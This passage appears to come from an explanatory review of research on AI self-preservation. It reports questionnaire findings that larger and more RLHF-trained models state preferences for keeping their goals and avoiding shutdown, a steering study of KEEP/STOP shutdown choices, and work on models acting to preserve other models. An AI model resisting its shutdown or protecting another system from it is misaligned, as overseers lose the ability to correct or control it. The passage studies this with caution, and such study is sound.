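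Even a consistent bias wouldn't show that the model had reasoned about its options, because it might have learned from human writing that characters under threat usually want to live. Training can also change what models say about shutdown. Perez and colleagues (2023) used questionnaires and found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. Models with more training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models had no opportunity to act on these stated preferences.

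The same caution applies to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), in which a small model chose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The study treats KEEP as a response that resembles self-preservation, not as proof of a motive. It tests whether changing the model's internal activity can make it choose STOP more often without altering its answers to unrelated questions.

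Potter and colleagues (2026) studied models that act to preserve another model. Keeping another system running doesn't obviously give a model more options, unless the model expects help in return. It might do so out of something like loyalty, because it misunderstood its instructions, or because the other system is useful for the task. If models protect others for reasons like these, they might resist their own shutdown for the same reasons, without considering the options they would lose.
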